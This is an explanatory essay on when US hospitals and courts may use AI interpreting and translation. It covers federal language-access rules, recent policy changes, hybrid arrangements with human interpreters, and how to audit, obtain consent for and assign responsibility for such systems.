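An AI system can book a visit if it sends the date, time and place in a written template that a translator has checked in advance. It should transfer the call if the patient starts describing symptoms, because a mistranslation could then delay treatment.

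Suppose a woman who speaks Mixteco, an indigenous language of Mexico, arrives at a hospital at 3 a.m. with severe abdominal pain. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reports that Mixteco has more than 50 variants, that speakers of one often can't understand another, and that staff often assume Mixteco speakers know Spanish. The hospital should first identify her variant, then call two interpreting services at once. If her brother speaks Spanish, he can interpret between Mixteco and Spanish while a professional on the phone interprets between Spanish and English. This is easier to arrange than finding someone who interprets directly between Mixteco and English.

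Staff should use AI only if the system supports the patient's variant of Mixteco and someone has tested it. Otherwise, pointing and simple gestures are safer than fluent sentences in the wrong language. Once a Mixteco interpreter joins, the doctor should repeat the questions about allergies, medicines and pregnancy.

For planned surgery, the hospital can wait for a professional interpreter, and the wait may be short. In a study the Commission cites, bedside phone access to interpreters made patients more likely to meet the requirements for informed consent, including understanding the reasons for a procedure and its risks. AI can still draft the written consent form for a translator to correct.

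A judge should postpone a guilty plea if no qualified interpreter is available. A defendant in custody may spend more nights in jail as a result, so the court should move the case to the front of the queue for a remote interpreter. It shouldn't offer the defendant a quicker hearing with AI, because he would have a strong reason to accept a system whose mistakes he can't detect.

### What US health rules require

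Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars US healthcare providers that receive federal money from discriminating by national origin. The detailed rules, as they stood on 20 July 2026, are in *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Language help must be free, accurate and timely, and the provider must offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs interpreting. If a provider uses machine translation for text that is critical, technical or otherwise has to be accurate, a qualified human translator must review it.

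Whether the review requirement covers live speech seems to depend on how the system works. eCFR's *Definitions* describes machine translation as "text-based", "sometimes with an option for audio input or output". This fits a system like LingualAI, which translates a transcript and reads out the result. A hospital could hardly use such a system alone in a critical conversation, because a translator can't review each sentence before the patient hears it. A speech-to-speech model may fall outside the definition, since it doesn't have to translate from a finished text. But this exemption would help a hospital little, because it must still offer a qualified interpreter.

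The definition of a qualified interpreter appears to mean a person, because it refers to an interpreter "who" has demonstrated proficiency and follows the profession's ethics. A company might still argue that its software qualifies, since the definition doesn't contain the word "human", although the provision on machine translation does. The definition also requires interpreting "without changes, omissions, or additions", a standard that even professionals in the clinical studies didn't meet. According to Haynes, California's rules don't recognise AI as a stand-alone substitute for an interpreter. She cites a December 2024 letter in which the health department, HHS, allowed AI to support translation but not to replace a human interpreter in clinical, legal or consent-related conversations.

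The rules on relatives are more flexible than the rule on machine translation. According to eCFR, a hospital may rely on an untrained adult, or even a child, in an emergency that threatens someone's safety, provided it is looking for a qualified interpreter who then confirms or supplements what that person said. An accompanying adult may also interpret if the patient asks for this in private, with a qualified interpreter present. The provision on machine translation has no emergency exception. Read literally, the rules would let a hospital use a ten-year-old for the first few minutes of an emergency but not a well-tested, text-based AI system. Regulators could reasonably apply the same temporary exception to AI, with the same check afterwards.

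Patients don't have to accept an interpreter, so presumably someone who turns down a genuine offer could use AI to book a flu jab. The hospital should record the offer so it can show that the patient had a choice.

### Federal policy since 2025

In March 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States. It also revoked an order from 2000 that had required federal agencies to plan how people with limited English could use their services. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights points out that the new order lets agencies decide whether to keep offering translation.

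Some agencies have since withdrawn support. On 14 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security rescinded its 2011 language guidance for organisations it funds, according to the immigration lawyers' association AILA in *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026). HHS has also changed how it enforces Title VI, the civil rights law behind many language access duties. Under a final rule covered in KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), HHS no longer uses disparate impact as a test of discrimination. A policy has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than others, intentionally or not.

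Suppose a hospital replaces its Somali interpreters with a poor AI system only to save money. Under a disparate-impact test, HHS could look at the effect on Somali patients. Without that test, a Title VI complaint would probably need evidence that the hospital intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals can't sue for disparate impact under Title VI, so HHS's own enforcement mattered.

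The interpreter requirement under Section 1557 is separate and was still in the federal code in July. Courts have removed other parts of the same 2024 regulation. *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026), from the employee benefits organisation IFEBP, describes a ruling against the regulation's provisions on gender identity. A hospital should therefore check the current text before signing a contract. It should also check local law, because six states, Washington, D.C., and at least 35 counties and municipalities have their own language access requirements.

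The Commission recommends that Congress consider turning the order from 2000 into law. It found that AI translation had become more accurate and could save money, but still made random errors and added material nobody had written or said. It supports using AI with quality checks such as human reviewers.

### Rules for courts

Spulak (2025) wrote *Machine Translation* as guidance for the National Center for State Courts, which advises US state courts. The guidance tells courts never to use machine translation for court events, for legal or procedural information, or for long or complex conversations. Courts may use it to give simple directions, refer people to services or get a first idea of what someone needs. The guidance is not law, and it predates the newest speech models.

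Even directions can carry legal risk. Someone who asks for a courtroom and goes to the wrong one may miss a hearing. Spulak also warns that a simple question can become complex, so staff need training to notice the change and call an interpreter. In one pilot, software kept translating "court" as words for sports courts. This confused people, and the staff couldn't see why because they didn't speak the other language.

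In the European Union, Directive 2010/64/EU entitles suspects who don't speak the language of criminal proceedings to interpreting that is good enough to keep the proceedings fair, and to complain if it isn't. The directive doesn't mention AI, but it says countries should try to set up registers of qualified interpreters and translators, so its drafters evidently had human interpreters in mind. The directive applies in Ireland, where the Courts Service is considering AI. An Irish court that used AI in a criminal case would have to show that the defendant could understand the case against him and defend himself, and a low average error rate wouldn't establish that.

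### Three ways to combine people and AI

In the first arrangement, AI starts the conversation and a human interpreter is on call. If a clinic has 1,000 conversations a week and transfers 15% of them, interpreters handle only 150, but this works only if those 150 are the ones that need an interpreter. Staff can't detect a mistranslation that sounds plausible, so the clinic should also transfer conversations automatically, for example when the topic moves from scheduling to symptoms or when repeated questions fail to clear up a doubt. The clinic must also measure how long transfers take in each language, because a Khmu speaker has no human backup at night if no Khmu interpreter is available then.

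The second arrangement keeps the interpreter in charge and gives her AI tools. Software might show her the numbers and drug names it detects, so she doesn't have to remember them all. Interpreting companies also use AI to route calls and match patients with interpreters, according to Haynes. This could shorten waits without letting a machine interpret anything.

Another arrangement reverses the roles, so the AI interprets and a person supervises. Opalite flags medium- and high-risk content for human review and lets staff correct translations during the conversation. A correction may still arrive after the patient has heard the mistake, so the system has to alert her to the mistake. A supervisor who watches several conversations at once will also miss parts of each.

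The third arrangement is human post-editing, in which a person corrects the AI's draft, and it works only for text. Interpreters at Children's Hospital Los Angeles correct AI drafts of discharge instructions this way. According to Haynes, more than 99% of the Spanish summaries were "medically acceptable", but the software's maker, Jaide Health, ran that evaluation itself, using the interpreters' feedback.

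A success rate that high may lead reviewers to skim. If 1% of drafts are unacceptable and an interpreter checks 30 a day, she will see a bad one about every three days, after dozens of good ones. The hospital can add a few deliberately faulty drafts to the queue, before anything goes to a family, and see whether reviewers catch them. It should also give reviewers enough time to compare every dose and negative with the English.

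### Do strict rules leave people with nothing?

Supporters of wider AI use can point out that a rule against AI in court doesn't help people who need an interpreter now and don't get one. California Rural Legal Assistance describes a Los Angeles judge who refused to wait for a Spanish interpreter at a hearing that could have led to a tenant's lockout. The tenant learned what had happened only after the hearing. In another eviction case, a court asked a Cantonese-speaking tenant's lawyer to interpret for her, although they shared no language.

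Healthcare has similar gaps. Contra Costa Health requires a person to check AI translations used in direct communication with patients, but gives clinicians some discretion in emergencies. For example, they may use AI to share laboratory results or treatment instructions when no interpreter is available. Banning this could leave a patient with no explanation.

The best reply is that many of these people go without an interpreter because staff don't call one. California Rural Legal Assistance reports that self-help staff at the Pasadena courthouse routinely turned people away when no bilingual colleague was there, instead of using a phone interpreter. A cheap AI system would make it even easier not to call. In Yuba County, an office gave a Dari-speaking survivor of domestic violence a packet of English restraining-order forms and told her to complete it with Google Translate, which allowed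 the office to treat her as someone it had helped.

Bad interpreting can also be worse than none. A judge without an interpreter knows the defendant doesn't understand and can postpone the hearing. If an AI system interprets badly, the hearing looks fair, and the defendant may have trouble proving that it wasn't.

These arguments support a narrow exception. Hospital staff may use AI temporarily if waiting would do harm, they have called a qualified interpreter, and someone will recheck the important facts. They should log each use and how long an interpreter took to join. If the log shows that AI interpreted for Mam speakers on 40 of the last 50 nights when they needed help, the hospital has a staffing problem and should hire a Mam interpreter or find another phone service. The exception shouldn't apply to court hearings, because a judge can postpone them.

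### Running the service

**Consent.** People should know that they are talking through AI, that it can make mistakes and that they can have a human interpreter instead. As with warnings, a professional should translate this information in advance. A patient doesn't have much of a choice if AI is available today but an interpreter is three weeks away. Spulak cites the SAFE-AI Task Force, an interpreting industry group, which wants people to be able to refuse AI with confidence that a human will arrive in good time.

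Anyone in the conversation should be able to switch from the AI to a human interpreter at any time without giving a reason. Many patients can't read a button labelled "interpreter" in English, and the Commission heard that older people in particular often struggle with digital tools. The system should therefore recognise a spoken request, and staff should show patients a simple gesture or picture card that makes the same request.

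A conversation is very hard to audit without a recording, because reviewers need the original audio and the AI's output to investigate a complaint. But the SAFE-AI Task Force wants people to be able to refuse data storage without penalty. Hospitals can reduce this conflict by asking separately whether they may keep the recording for safety checks and whether the AI company may use it to train its models. Anyone who refuses the first request should get a human interpreter. Staff shouldn't use the free Google Translate app for patient conversations, because Haynes reports that it doesn't comply with US health privacy law.

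Bilingual reviewers should audit a random sample of conversations, plus extra ones in rare languages and on high-stakes topics. If a fault affects one conversation in 50, a random sample of 20 has only a 33% chance of including an affected conversation, while a sample of 100 has an 87% chance. Complaints can't replace audits, since most people the AI misinterprets never find out.

**Incident reports.** Staff and patients need to be able to report errors easily and in their own language. Spulak recommends deciding in advance who will judge a complaint, what evidence they will use and what remedies they can offer. Haynes wants California's Medicaid contracts to require reports on AI use, including its volume, languages and incidents. When reviewers confirm a serious error, the hospital should contact the patient and look for others who heard the same mistake.

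**Responsibility.** A clinician at one Californian network told Haynes, "If you sign it, it's your responsibility." That rule is fair to a translator who has checked a document, but not to a doctor who signs a Spanish leaflet she can't read. For live interpreting, the hospital should name a senior person who approves each language and use, receives the incident reports and can switch the system off. The contract should require the company to preserve evidence and disclose known faults. It should also say who pays when an error harms someone, so that the patient doesn't have to wait while the hospital and the company argue over blame.
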